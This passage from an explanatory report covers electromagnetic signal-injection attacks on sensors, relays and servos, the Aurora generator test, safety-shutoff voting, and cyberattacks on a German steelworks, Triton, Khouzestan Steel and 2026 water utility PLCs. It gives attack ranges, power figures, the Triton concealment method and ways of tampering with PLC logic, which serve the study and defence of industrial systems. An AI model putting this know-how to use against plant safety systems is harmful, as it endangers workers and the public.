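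The last question is whether the furnace's separate limit sensor would stop it from overheating. In the incubator, a separate sensor did cap the temperature. In the test chamber, both sensors went wrong together. A trade-press article, Control Global's *ANALOG sensors can be hacked and OT network monitoring can’t detect it*, warns that a weakness in such a common component could defeat redundancy and safety systems, which would be a common-cause failure. This is possible, but to hide overheating, the same transmission would have to lower both readings far enough at the same time. Two sensors with different amplifiers, cables and positions are less likely to respond alike than two thermocouples in one small chamber. (The section on safety shutoffs explains how plants arrange these sensors.)

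### Filters and shields

To prevent rectification, a filter must remove the radio wave before it reaches the first transistor. Manufacturers fit filters there, but Tu and colleagues found that ordinary ones were not enough. An amplifier normally cancels interference that is identical on both input wires, but a thermocouple's wires are made of different metals, so the interference on them differs and some of it remains. Waves can also enter through the amplifier's power and output connections, which need their own filters.

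Shielding has similar limits. A shielded cable works only if its metal sleeve gives the interference an easy path to earth. Many industrial thermocouples are already connected to earth at the furnace, and a second connection at the other end of the cable can let a current flow between the two and carry interference into the amplifier. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes how an attacker can also alter a sensor's readings from another room by sending a signal through the ground wire of the power supply.

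Jiang and colleagues rate both filters and shields as having "low" robustness because an attacker can transmit more power. That rating looks harsh given their own example of a shield that weakens radio waves by 40 decibels, which forces the attacker to use 10,000 times as much power for the same effect. The attack in the incubator experiment would need 40 kilowatts instead of 4 watts, and a transmitter that powerful would be hard to hide in the next room. At 4 watts, the range would fall from 5.8 metres to about 6 centimetres, according to the open-space formula. The harder problem is achieving 40 decibels of shielding in a real product with a screen, buttons and air holes.

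Replacing metal cable with optical fibre avoids the problem along the replaced stretches, because radio waves do not induce a current in glass. The survey rates this defence highly, but it requires an expensive redesign, and a thermocouple still needs some metal wire.

### A detector for the interference

Where complete shielding is impractical, Tu and colleagues propose building a small radio receiver into the thermometer. It connects close to the amplifier and checks for strong signals at the frequencies known to disturb that circuit. Like an AM radio, it shifts each band to one fixed frequency, so a single circuit can check several bands in turn. If it detects a signal, the device's software can mark the temperature as unreliable, or estimate the error and subtract it.

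The team simulated this design and then tried the idea with an inexpensive radio receiver, which detected a transmission from three metres away. They did not measure how often it would miss an attack, or show that software could correct a false temperature accurately enough to keep an incubator safe.

False alarms are the main obstacle to detecting these attacks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that existing detectors cannot reliably distinguish an attack from harmless radio noise. Hospitals are full of phones and other transmitters that produce such noise. An incubator also has no obviously safe response to an alarm. Switching off the heater protects the baby from overheating but lets the cabin cool, so the device would need a second, trustworthy temperature measurement or a nurse who comes quickly.

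## Relays and motors: commands that are blocked or altered

Even when a controller has an accurate temperature reading, its command can be blocked or altered on the way to the heater. The command passes through a relay, a motor circuit or both, and someone can tamper with these without touching the sensors or the software. The relay faults below are ordinary engineering knowledge, while the evidence on motors comes from laboratories and from test flights of a small drone. The Aurora test, in which a wrongly timed circuit breaker wrecked a generator, was a staged experiment, and none of the equipment described here used AI.

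### Inside a relay

In a typical relay, current turns a coil into an electromagnet, which attracts a hinged piece of iron called the armature. The armature pushes a pair of contacts together and completes the circuit that feeds the machine. When the current stops, a spring pulls the armature back and the contacts separate. A few hundredths of an amp in the coil can switch a heater that draws 10 amps. In some relays, the contacts touch at rest and separate when current flows in the coil.

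If the coil burns out or loses its supply, the armature stays at rest whatever the controller commands. Dirt, a broken hinge or an object someone has wedged inside can block the armature in either position.

The contacts can also weld together. They bounce for an instant as they close, and an electric arc between them melts small spots of metal. Motors heat the contacts especially strongly because a motor may draw six times its normal current while starting. Heat in a given resistance rises with the square of the current, so the contacts heat 36 times as fast. If the molten spots fuse, the spring may be too weak to separate the contacts, and the machine keeps running after the coil is switched off.

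A wire joining the two sides of the contacts has the same effect as a weld, but the relay still clicks open and shut. Technicians sometimes fit such a wire to test a machine and forget to remove it.

An intruder who can only send commands could still wear out a relay. If its contacts last for 100,000 operations, they would wear out in nearly two years at one operation every ten minutes, but in 28 hours at one per second. A controller can prevent this by enforcing a minimum time between operations.

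### Stopping a machine by removing power

Engineers can wire a stop button in two ways. In one circuit, pressing the button sends current to a relay coil, which separates the contacts and stops the machine. In the other, current flows through the coil while the machine runs, and pressing the button cuts the current and stops the machine. The table shows what happens when somebody presses the button after each fault, assuming the machine has its own power supply.

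| Fault | Circuit that needs power to stop the machine | Circuit that stops it when power is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire to the coil | Keeps running | Has already stopped |
| Burnt-out coil | Keeps running | Has already stopped |
| No power for the control circuit | Keeps running | Has already stopped |
| Stray voltage that energises the coil | Has already stopped | Keeps running |
| Armature blocked in the running position | Keeps running | Keeps running |
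| Contacts welded | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Wire bypassing the contacts | Keeps running | Keeps running |

Safety circuits usually stop the machine when power is lost, because broken wires and failed supplies are common and the stop makes them noticeable. In a circuit that needs power to stop the machine, a broken wire may go unnoticed until an emergency. Under signal injection, however, the usual design is the less safe one, because an attacker who can hold a false voltage on the coil's wire keeps the machine running.

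Neither circuit survives a weld. A common remedy is to put two relays in series, so that either can stop the machine. If each fails to open once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If 5% of failures affect both relays at once, perhaps because the same surge welds both sets of contacts, the figure is closer to one in 20,000. One wire around the pair defeats both. (Furnaces add separate limit sensors, some of which vote, as the section on safety shutoffs explains.)

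Stopping is also not always safe. An attacker can stop a machine that needs continuous power by cutting a wire, which is dangerous if the machine is a ventilator or a drone in flight.

### What the controller knows

The log entry "heater on" usually means that the controller sent the command. *Electromagnetic Induction Attacks Against Embedded Systems* (Selvaraj et al., 2018) points out that such systems rely on a mechanism responding predictably to the signal they issue. An AI model that plans from its own past commands relies on this too. If the relay fails to close and the room stays cold, a model that is still learning may lower its estimate of the heater's power. It would then overheat the room once somebody repaired the relay.

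Only a separate sensor can confirm the result, and what it confirms depends on where it is. Some relays have an extra pair of contacts that moves with the armature, which reveals a blocked armature but not a bypass wire. A current sensor on the heater's supply would detect the bypass wire, since current would flow while the relay was open. It would also reveal a weld or a broken heating element within a second, whereas the room thermometer might take half an hour to show a clear difference. A current reading can't confirm that a pump is moving water, because the motor can still spin when the shaft is broken.

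Detecting the attack does not restore control either. Dayanıklı (2021) explains in *Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber–Physical Systems* why false commands to actuators are harder to counter than false sensor readings. Software can compare a suspicious reading with others and discard it, but nothing between the attacked wire and the motor can reject a false command. If the controller notices the problem and sends a correction, the interference overrides the correction too.

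### Few studies of relays themselves

Researchers have published very little on tampering with relays from outside the case. The survey by Jiang and colleagues includes attacks on motors, a valve and power converters, but none on a relay.

A strong magnet could in principle attract a relay's armature or hold it in place. Far from a magnet, doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth and the rate at which it changes with distance to a sixteenth. The pull on a piece of iron depends on the product of the two, so it falls to 1/128. The magnet would therefore have to be very close to the relay, and somebody that close could often open the cabinet. Radio waves should have little direct effect, because an armature takes several milliseconds to move. A radio wave reverses thousands of times or more in that time, so its pushes on the current cancel out.

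The transistor that switches the coil is a more likely weak point, because transistors can turn a radio wave into a steady current. The closest published experiment was on an electric car charger, which controls its output with transistors instead of moving contacts. Dayanıklı turned these transistors on with radio-frequency interference, but needed relatively high power. Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems*, note that switching them at the wrong moment could cause a short circuit and burn out the converter. No comparable result exists for an ordinary relay, perhaps because relays resist such attacks or because nobody has tried them.

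### Pulses that set an angle

Researchers have studied servo motors much more closely. A servo turns an arm to a chosen angle and holds it there. Servos move the joints of small robots and the control surfaces of model aircraft. The controller sends the servo a pulse every 20 milliseconds, and the length of the pulse sets the angle, a method called pulse-width modulation.

If pulses of 1 to 2 milliseconds cover 180°, the angle from the centre is

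*θ* = (*w* − 1.5) × 180°

where *w* is the pulse length in milliseconds. A pulse of 1.5 milliseconds centres the arm. An error of 0.1 milliseconds moves it 18°, so a gripper at the end of a 30-centimetre arm would miss its target by about 9 centimetres. Many servos cover only 90° with the same pulses, and the error is then 9°.

A servo contains a feedback loop that compares the arm's position with the angle the pulse specifies. The loop can correct for a heavy load, but if the pulse is false, it moves the arm accurately to the wrong angle. Most simple servos also have no wire to send their position back to the controller. To measure the angle in the drone experiments below, Dayanıklı had to attach an encoder, a sensor that measures rotation.

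### From a few centimetres to half a metre

Digital servos like those in these experiments time a pulse from when the voltage rises to when it falls, so a brief dip in the voltage can register as the end of the pulse. Selvaraj and colleagues used a changing magnetic field to create such a dip. Dayanıklı describes a demonstration with an amplifier rated at only 4 watts. The controller sent 2-millisecond pulses, but the servo responded as if they lasted 1.5 milliseconds and turned 45°, from one end of its range to the centre.

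The method's range is only a few centimetres, and in the demonstration the servo's cable was wound around the magnetic ring that produced the field. The attacking signal also had to be in step with the pulses, or the servo jumped about at random. A dip can only shorten a pulse, so this signal could turn the servo in only one direction.

Radio-frequency signals removed the need for precise timing and extended the range. Dayanıklı tested them indoors at 20 watts on a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.1 metres. The signals targeted the servos that move the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll. From 50 centimetres away, the interference blocked the controller's commands and the ailerons stayed still. From 25 centimetres, it turned them to a series of chosen angles while the controller was commanding them to stay centred. Controlling a servo takes a stronger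 signal than blocking it because the servo has to register the false pulse as a valid command.

For the flight tests, the team fixed the transmitter to the drone, 15 centimetres from its body. In one test, blocking locked the ailerons at 32° while the drone was turning. The autopilot detected the unwanted roll and commanded the opposite angle, but the ailerons did not move. When the attack ended after 2.4 seconds, the drone was nearly upside down and had dropped about 10 metres. The ailerons then responded again, but too late to prevent a crash. In another test, a false command turned the ailerons to −36° for 1.7 seconds. The drone made a full roll and recovered. These two flights are good evidence that an autopilot with working sensors can lose control of an aircraft this way. They do not show that blocking is generally more dangerous than false commands, because the blocking attack also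 lasted longer.

Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues report in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022) that they could block every actuator they tested but could control only servos from two manufacturers. In wired tests, the interference also stopped several ordinary motors with electronic speed controllers, and none of them recovered. They fed the signal straight into the circuit in those tests, so the results don't show the attack's range.

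Extending the range would take much more power. From simulations and the indoor results, Dayanıklı estimated that controlling the ailerons from one metre would need 3.3 kilowatts with the same antenna, or 611 watts with one twice as wide. With the original antenna, that is 165 times the power for four times the distance. The increase would be only 16 times for a radio wave far from its antenna, but these attacks rely on the magnetic field close to the antenna, which weakens faster. Jiang and colleagues give 15 centimetres as the longest published range for magnetic attacks, which matches the flight tests but is less than the 50 centimetres achieved indoors. Either distance is more practical against a fixed device than a moving aircraft, and their survey lists one attack that controlled the motor of a smart lock.

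Optical fibre, which the previous section described as a defence for sensor cables, can also carry commands to a servo. The drone team's autopilot switched the attacking transmitter on and off through optical fibres, so that the interference could not prevent the team from ending the attack.

### Comparing two copies of a command

Where the cable stays metal, the motor cannot check a command itself, because it may be little more than a coil of wire. Zhang and Rasmussen instead enable the controller to detect changes to its signal. The controller sends one copy of the signal along the main wire towards the actuator and an identical copy along a reference wire that leads only to the detector. An amplifier enlarges any difference between them.

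Interference reaches both wires, so the method works only if they respond differently, for example because one is longer or better shielded. If the reference wire picks up 1/*K* as much as the main wire, the amplifier's output is

*G* × [*P* × (*K* − 1)/*K* + *n*]

where *G* is the amplification, *P* is the strength of the interference on the main wire and *n* is electrical noise. If the wires respond identically, *K* is 1 and the interference cancels out. If *K* is 2, half of it remains, and if *K* is 10, 90% remains. A simple circuit raises an alarm when the output exceeds a threshold set just above the noise, so the controller does not have to sample the signal rapidly.

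The researchers tested this on a circuit for a loudspeaker, which is also an actuator. They fed interference directly into the wire 240 times, and the detector caught it every time, with no false alarms in their measurements. The weakest interference was nearly 50 decibels below the legitimate sound, too faint to matter much. They also transmitted interference from an antenna 2 centimetres above the wire. The detector caught the stronger signals at every frequency they tried but missed some of the weakest, which fell below the threshold.

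The wiring helped the detector because the main wire formed a loop that picked up interference easily, while the reference wire was short. In a finished product, the two wires might run side by side and respond more alike. Zhang and Rasmussen offer a proof that, with suitable settings, the detector can always catch an attack strong enough to matter, but the proof treats *K* as a single number. In practice, *K* changes with frequency, so a designer would need to check that it never comes close to 1.

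The experiments covered only the low-power wire that carries the command, because the team's equipment could not easily inject a signal into the high-power wire that drives the actuator. The method cannot detect a welded contact, which lies beyond the wire, or a false command from a network intruder, which would travel identically along both wires.

### The Aurora test

In the most famous demonstration of a harmful command, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used a protective relay to destroy a diesel generator in March 2007. A protective relay monitors an electrical circuit and opens its breaker, a heavy-duty switch, when it detects a fault. Modern protective relays are small computers that can both open and close the breaker. Andy Greenberg describes the test, called Aurora, in his book *Sandworm* (2019). The generator weighed 27 tons and could produce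 2.25 megawatts, and the attack used about 30 lines of code.

In North America, the grid's voltage completes 60 cycles a second, and the voltage of a generator connected to it must rise and fall at the same moments. When a breaker disconnects the generator, its engine has almost no load to push against, so the generator speeds up. At 61 cycles a second, it gains one full cycle, or 360°, on the grid every second, so it is 60° ahead after a sixth of a second.

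If both voltages have the size *V* and are out of step by an angle *δ*, the voltage across the open breaker reaches

2*V* × sin(*δ*/2)

At 5°, this voltage is about 9% of *V*, and at 60° it equals *V*. When the breaker closes, it drives a sudden current through the generator. The current is more than 11 times as large at 60° as at 5°, and the forces on the windings, which are proportional to the square of the current, are about 130 times as large. The grid is far more powerful than one generator, so it pulls the rotor sharply back into step while the engine is still pushing the other way, which strains the shaft and coupling between the engine and the generator.

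A protective relay normally prevents this with a synchronism check, which lets the breaker close only when the two sides are in step. According to Greenberg, the Idaho team had reversed this logic, so the relay opened the breaker while the generator was in step and closed it once the generator had drifted out of step. The machine jolted each time, threw off pieces of its rubber coupling and began to smoke. The test took about three minutes, including pauses to assess the damage. The attack did not require anyone to touch the generator or falsify its sensor readings.

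Other protection may be too slow to help. Mark Zeller, an engineer at the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, wrote in *Myth or Reality* (2011) that ordinary generator protection typically takes about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second, to block the breaker from closing. The delay keeps the generator from shutting down at every brief disturbance on the grid. But in that time, the generator in the example above would be 90° ahead.

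The test confirmed what power engineers already knew from accidents, that badly timed switching can destroy a generator. How easily an attacker could do this elsewhere is disputed. The attacker must first gain control of the relay or breaker, as in the intrusions into industrial controllers described in a later section, and then get past the synchronism check. Engineers at Schweitzer argued in 2009 that utilities could reduce the risk with equipment they already had. Schweitzer sells such equipment and so had an interest in that conclusion, but with a second synchronism check in a separate device, reprogramming one relay would not have been enough.

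It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger power stations. A big turbine usually connects to the grid through a transformer, which limits the sudden current. Its rotor may also store more energy relative to its output. A rotor with four times as much takes twice as long to drift to the same angle, which gives the protection more time to act. Damage to one diesel generator doesn't show how many other machines have enough margin to avoid it.

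## Safety shutoffs: furnaces and chemical plants

A safety shutoff is equipment, separate from normal control, that brings a process to a safe state when the process passes a limit. It should work even if the controller, or an AI model that sets its targets, gets everything wrong. The incubator's separate air sensor, which stopped the heating at 38.5 °C, was a simple example. Furnaces and chemical plants need the same protection on a larger scale, because overheated metal or gas can kill people.

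The first example, a foundry, is hypothetical. The next three incidents happened at real plants in Germany, Saudi Arabia and Iran, but the attackers got in through computer networks, and nobody has reported that AI was involved.

### Three faults in a foundry

Suppose a foundry keeps a tonne of molten aluminium at 750 °C in an electric furnace. An AI model reads a thermocouple in the metal and sets the heater's power, up to 60 kilowatts. Holding the temperature steady takes 20 kilowatts, which replaces the heat the furnace loses. At full power, the other 40 kilowatts heat the metal by about 2 °C a minute.

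A separate over-temperature limit has its own thermocouple and no connection to the AI. While it measures less than 800 °C, it supplies current to the coil of a relay that feeds the heater. At 800 °C it cuts the current, the relay opens, and the heater shuts off and stays off until somebody resets the limit by hand.

Now suppose a fault or signal injection freezes the AI's temperature reading at 740 °C. The AI adds power to make up the missing 10 °C. The reading doesn't change, so the AI keeps adding power until the heater is at its maximum. About 25 minutes later the metal reaches 800 °C and the limit cuts the power.

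The AI could have corrected this fault itself. After ten minutes at full power, the metal should be 20 °C hotter, so an unchanged reading contradicts what the model has learned about the furnace. If its designers had included a check for this, the AI could have returned the heater to 20 kilowatts and asked for a measurement with a hand-held thermometer. A reading that froze at exactly 750 °C would be harder to catch, because the AI would leave the heater at 20 kilowatts and everything would look normal until someone added cold metal.

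If a relay's contacts weld together, or somebody bypasses them with a wire, nothing changes in normal operation because the relay is supposed to be closed. The fault causes harm only when something else also goes wrong. Suppose the electronic unit that regulates the heater's power jams at its maximum. When the metal passes 800 °C, the limit cuts the current to the relay's coil, but the heater stays on. The AI has an accurate reading and can command zero power, but the jammed unit doesn't respond. The AI can only raise an alarm so that a person switches off the supply. If the power unit still worked, the AI could turn the heat down even though the relay could not shut the heater off.

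In the last case, the relay works, but the installer connected the limit to the AI's thermocouple to save money. The thermocouple ages and starts reading 60 °C too low. The AI holds the reading at 750 °C, so the metal is at 810 °C. The limit receives the same reading, so it would not act until the metal reached 860 °C.

The AI has very little evidence of this fault. If heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the metal and a 25 °C room, holding the metal at 810 °C takes 21.7 kilowatts instead of 20, and a worn lining or a badly fitting lid would cause the same increase. A more capable model might notice a little sooner, but it couldn't give the limit its own sensor. With one, the limit would have cut the power before the metal reached 810 °C.

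### Two votes out of three

A limit sensor can fail by missing a real overheating or by stopping a furnace that is working normally. False stops affect safety as well as cost, because staff tired of them may bypass the limit. Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of failure but increases the other, as with a driverless car's camera and lidar. Two-out-of-three voting, in which any two of three sensors can stop the furnace, reduces both.

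The table assumes that each sensor has a 1% chance of missing an overheating and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an overheating | Chance of stopping a healthy furnace |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can stop the furnace | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
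| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last row follows from counting the ways in which a vote can go wrong. If each sensor fails with probability *p*, the chance that exactly two fail is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three fail is *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which for *p* = 0.01 is 0.000298, or about one in 3,400.

The 1% depends partly on maintenance. Years may pass without an overheating, so a failed limit sensor can go unnoticed until somebody tests it. If a sensor fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it every year, each failure lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the sensor is out of action for half a year in 50, or 1% of the time. Testing it every three months would cut that to 0.25%.

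The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Three identical sensors may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may miscalibrate all of them. If 5% of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures like these, which affect all three sensors at once, the vote fails 0.05% of the time from shared causes alone. Independent failures bring the total to about 0.08%, more than two and a half times the original figure.

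An attacker who disables any two of the three sensors at once removes the protection completely. The 0.03% figure does not apply to such an attack, because the failures are not random. One radio transmission shifted the readings of both thermocouples in the test chamber, but it would be unlikely to shift the reading of an optical pyrometer, which measures infrared light from hot metal, by the same amount.

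A correct vote also has no effect if the relay that carries it out is blocked. Suppose the three sensors feed one relay that fails to open 1% of the time. The shutoff then fails 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than with a single sensor and a perfect relay. Two independent relays in series would reduce this to about 0.04%.

The computers that count the votes can also fail, and many safety systems use three of those too. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a plant where the turbine stopped after one of three safety controllers failed, although the other two were still running. Voting can tolerate a failed controller only while the others stay synchronised and communicate reliably. Designers have the system stop the process when its vote can no longer be trusted. The same design choice was very important in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

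### What the standards require

The foundry's shared thermocouple would violate NFPA 86, the American National Fire Protection Association's standard for ovens and furnaces. The standard does not allow the operating temperature controller or its sensor to serve as the over-temperature limit. It also requires a broken circuit in the limit's sensor to have the same effect as overheating, so a cut wire stops the furnace. Like the incubator's alarm for broken sensors, the broken-circuit rule does not help against a false but plausible reading. An international standard, ISO 13577-4, covers the protective systems of industrial furnaces.

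Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, which applies a more general standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. In IEC 61511, the shutoff is called a safety instrumented system, and it includes the sensors, the safety controller and the valves or relays that the controller operates. A plant should not use the same device for control and for safety if the device's failure could both cause the danger and disable the protection. A failure of the foundry's shared thermocouple would do both. IEC 61511 permits an exception if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

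IEC 61511 also grades a safety function by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. Safety integrity level 1 allows a failure probability of 1% to 10%, level 2 allows 0.1% to 1%, and level 3 allows 0.01% to 0.1%. The calculation covers the whole chain from sensor to relay. The foundry's shutoff would be in the range for level 3 if judged only by its three sensors, but the single relay puts it in level 1.

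These probabilities describe accidental failures. In 2016, a year before attackers reached a safety system, a new edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement to assess the security of these systems against deliberate attacks.

### The German steelworks

In December 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reported in its annual security review, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*, that an attack had caused massive damage at a German steelworks. The account is less than 150 words long. According to the BSI, the attackers used targeted emails and elaborate deception to get into the office network, then worked their way into the production networks. Individual control components and whole installations began to fail more and more often. As a result, the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, which left it in an "undefined" state.

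A blast furnace has no shutoff switch like the relay in the foundry, so operators need working controls for some time after they decide to stop it. Hot air blown in near the bottom burns coke, a fuel made from coal, and the heat and gases turn iron ore into molten iron. The process normally runs day and night for years. To stop it safely, operators have to reduce the air supply, drain the iron and keep cooling water flowing around the walls. Iron left inside too long can solidify, and if the cooling fails, molten iron can burn through the wall.

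The BSI described the attackers as very advanced, with detailed knowledge of the plant's industrial controls and production processes. It did not name the company, give the date of the attack or identify any malware. It also did not report which components failed, whether a safety system was among them, or whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace.

Later accounts filled these gaps with inference. Lee, Assante and Conway (2014) examined the incident in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, a case study for the security training organisation SANS. They rated the report's credibility 4 out of 5, "probably true", because the BSI had a good record but was the only source. They rated the amount of technical information 2 out of 5. They could not tell how the attackers had moved from the office network to the plant or how they had caused the damage. They believed the damage was intentional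 because of its scale and the attackers' apparent expertise, which is suggestive but does not rule out an accident.

Some of the uncertainty came from translation. Lee and colleagues wrote that they could not tell what kind of furnace was involved, but the German word, *Hochofen*, means a blast furnace. They also took the BSI's description of the target group, *Betreiber von Industrieanlagen*, to mean that the emails went to industrial operators on the site. The phrase more naturally refers to companies that run industrial plants. CCDCOE's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, a summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports that the hackers reprogrammed the plant's controllers, a claim that does not appear in the BSI's account.

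The most detailed reconstruction is the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) from Idaho National Laboratory, which also ran the Aurora test. It names the victim as the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp and the likely furnace as Schwelgern 2 in Duisburg, the largest in Europe. It identifies the malware as Havex, a spying tool that searches a network for industrial equipment. In this account, Havex's repeated scanning overwhelmed control systems too old to cope with it, and the furnace overheated. The report puts the cost at $4 million in repairs and $6 million in lost revenue.

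This explanation is technically possible. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy, warns that Havex can crash common software that links industrial devices. But the evidence that this happened at the steelworks is weak. The BSI described Havex in a separate entry in the same review and did not connect it with the steelworks. Lee had already criticised a news article in 2015 for linking the two without proof, and pointed out that neither the BSI nor the victim had released further details. If scanning did crash the controls by accident, the attackers would not have needed the expertise in steelmaking that the BSI attributed to them.

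The identification of Thyssenkrupp is also disputed. According to The Register's *Real deal* (2016), Bloomberg had named the company, citing unnamed sources, and the company denied it. Idaho National Laboratory chose Schwelgern 2 because Thyssenkrupp announced in May 2014 that the furnace would close for several weeks of repairs and upgrades. It reopened in October. But the furnace was 21 years old, and blast furnace linings commonly need replacing after 15 to 20 years, so an ordinary overhaul would explain the closure equally well.

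The brief official account therefore remains the best evidence. It supports the claim that a network intrusion led to serious physical damage, but it doesn't show whether a safety shutoff failed, worked or played no part. Lee and colleagues took the lack of any sign of injuries as evidence of well-engineered safety systems. That may be right, but workers may also have escaped injury by luck or because they were far enough away.

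### Triton

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of an oil and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, was designed for the Triconex Tricon, a safety controller made by the French company Schneider Electric. The Tricon is a specialized PLC that monitors the plant and shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. According to Dark Reading's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware* (2020), the malware infected six controllers.

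Triton added code to the in-memory copy of the controller's firmware, the basic software that runs the device. CISA explains that this let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run their own programs, which could disable the safety system. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) that the attackers designed the malware to make the equipment behave unsafely while appearing to operate normally.

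In the foundry, this would be like replacing the program in the over-temperature limit with one that never cuts the power but still shows a green light. That change alone would not overheat the furnace. The attacker would also have to drive the temperature up through the normal controls or wait for an accident. *TRITON* (Carcano, 2018) reports that the attackers never delivered the harmful final part of their program, so we don't know what kind of accident they intended, if any.

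The attack failed because the malware caused a fault. A Tricon controller has three processors that run the same program and compare their results. The security firm Mandiant investigated and reported that the controllers began a safe shutdown when the code on these processors failed a consistency check. The plant stopped twice, and CISA says the interruption lasted several days. Investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown, in August.

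As with the gas turbine, the system stopped the plant when its own processors could no longer be relied on. But the safe outcome depended as much on the attackers' mistake as on the design, because voting between the three processors was not meant to catch intruders. If the attackers had placed the same working code on all three, the results would have matched and the comparison would have detected no fault.

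The attackers also tried to conceal failures. According to MITRE, they programmed the malware to return a controller to its normal running state if something went wrong. If the controller did not recover within a set time, the malware overwrote itself with invalid data, which would have made it harder to find.

A key switch on the front of the Tricon could have blocked the attack, though the intruders would still have had access to the network. In the "run" position, the switch prevents anyone from changing the controller's program over the network, but staff had left it in the "program" position.

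Mandiant, quoted by Security Affairs, concluded "with moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by accident. A group that only wanted to stop the plant would hardly have needed such complicated malware, because an emergency shutdown is the easiest thing to cause in a safety system.

According to Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active, researchers warn* (2019), early speculation about who was responsible focused on Iran, before researchers at FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, linked the malware to Russia. FireEye also found the same group inside a second industrial facility. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moscow's Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, which it accused of building tools for the attack.

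In March 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed an indictment against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. It alleges that he and others broke into the plant's systems between May and September 2017, then studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware* (2022) reported that the US then imposed sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's directors. No court has tested the charges. The attribution to Russia is based on the findings of a private security firm and several branches of the US government, so it is much better supported than any theory about the German steelworks.

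### Khouzestan Steel

On 27 June 2022, a group calling itself Gonjeshke Darande, or Predatory Sparrow, claimed to have attacked three of Iran's largest steel companies. It posted a video that appeared to come from a security camera at one of them, Khouzestan Steel in Ahvaz. In the video, workers leave the area before a machine on the production line spills molten steel and starts a large fire. The group claimed that it caused the fire and had planned the attack so that nobody would be hurt.

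The company confirmed only part of this. Khouzestan Steel announced that it had to stop work because of technical problems following "cyberattacks", the Associated Press reported that day. Its chief executive said that the attack had failed and had not damaged the production lines. An Iranian news outlet said instead that a power cut had already stopped the plant when the attack came.

The company's statement is good evidence that an attack took place and that production stopped, because the company had little reason to invent either. It is much less certain that the attackers caused the fire. A video of a machine spilling steel looks the same whether the machine received a false command or broke down. If the line had no power at the time, the video must show another moment or another part of the plant. Both sides also had reasons to favor their version, since the attackers wanted to look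 powerful and the company wanted to reassure its customers.

The Israeli security company Check Point examined malware it linked to the attack and found similarities with an earlier attack on Iran's railways. The malware locked people out of Windows computers, which could disrupt a steelworks but would not explain how anyone made a particular machine spill its contents. To do that, the attackers would have needed access to the machine's controller and a way past any interlock, a safety device that prevents dangerous movements. Some press reports have linked the group to Israel, which has not confirmed any involvement.

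If the video is genuine, it suggests that the group had access to the plant's cameras, which may be on a different network from the controllers.

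## Industrial controllers: the attacks on water systems in 2026

In 2026, intruders reached the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run pumps and valves at US water utilities. They locked staff out, and some utilities lost water pressure or had to run their equipment by hand. The best evidence for these incidents is a series of notices from US government agencies. The intruders came in over the internet without physically touching a sensor or a pump, and neither the agencies nor the press reported that AI controlled any of the affected systems.

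### A PLC's cycle, and what an intruder can change

A PLC continuously repeats three steps. It reads its inputs, such as a level sensor, and copies their values into memory. It then runs its program from beginning to end using those copies. Finally, it writes the results to its outputs, which switch relays, motors and valves. One cycle usually takes a few hundredths of a second or less.

Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a diagram that looks like the wiring of an old relay panel. Each rung has conditions on the left and an output on the right. The project file holds the whole program and its settings.

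Suppose a PLC controls the pump that fills a water tower's tank. The tank is 8 metres deep and holds 400 cubic metres. The town uses 25 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls by half a metre an hour while the pump is off. The pump delivers 75 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by a metre an hour while it is on. The program starts the pump when the level falls to 5 metres and stops it when the level reaches 7.

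None of this requires a network, but utilities add one so that staff can watch the plant on a screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI), and collect data from many sites in a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. An intruder who reaches the PLC through that network can attack in several ways.

| What the intruder changes | Effect on the tank | What the operators see |
|---|---|---|
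| Logic: the pump now stops at 9 metres instead of 7 | The pump never stops, and the tank overflows an hour after it should have | The true level, unless the intruder alters the display too |
| Displayed level: stuck at 6 metres | None at first, because the PLC uses its own reading | A normal level, even if the pump later fails |
| Password | None at first, because the program keeps running | Often the true level, but they cannot change the program |
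| Network address | None at first, unless another controller needs this one's readings | A blank, or the last reading that arrived |

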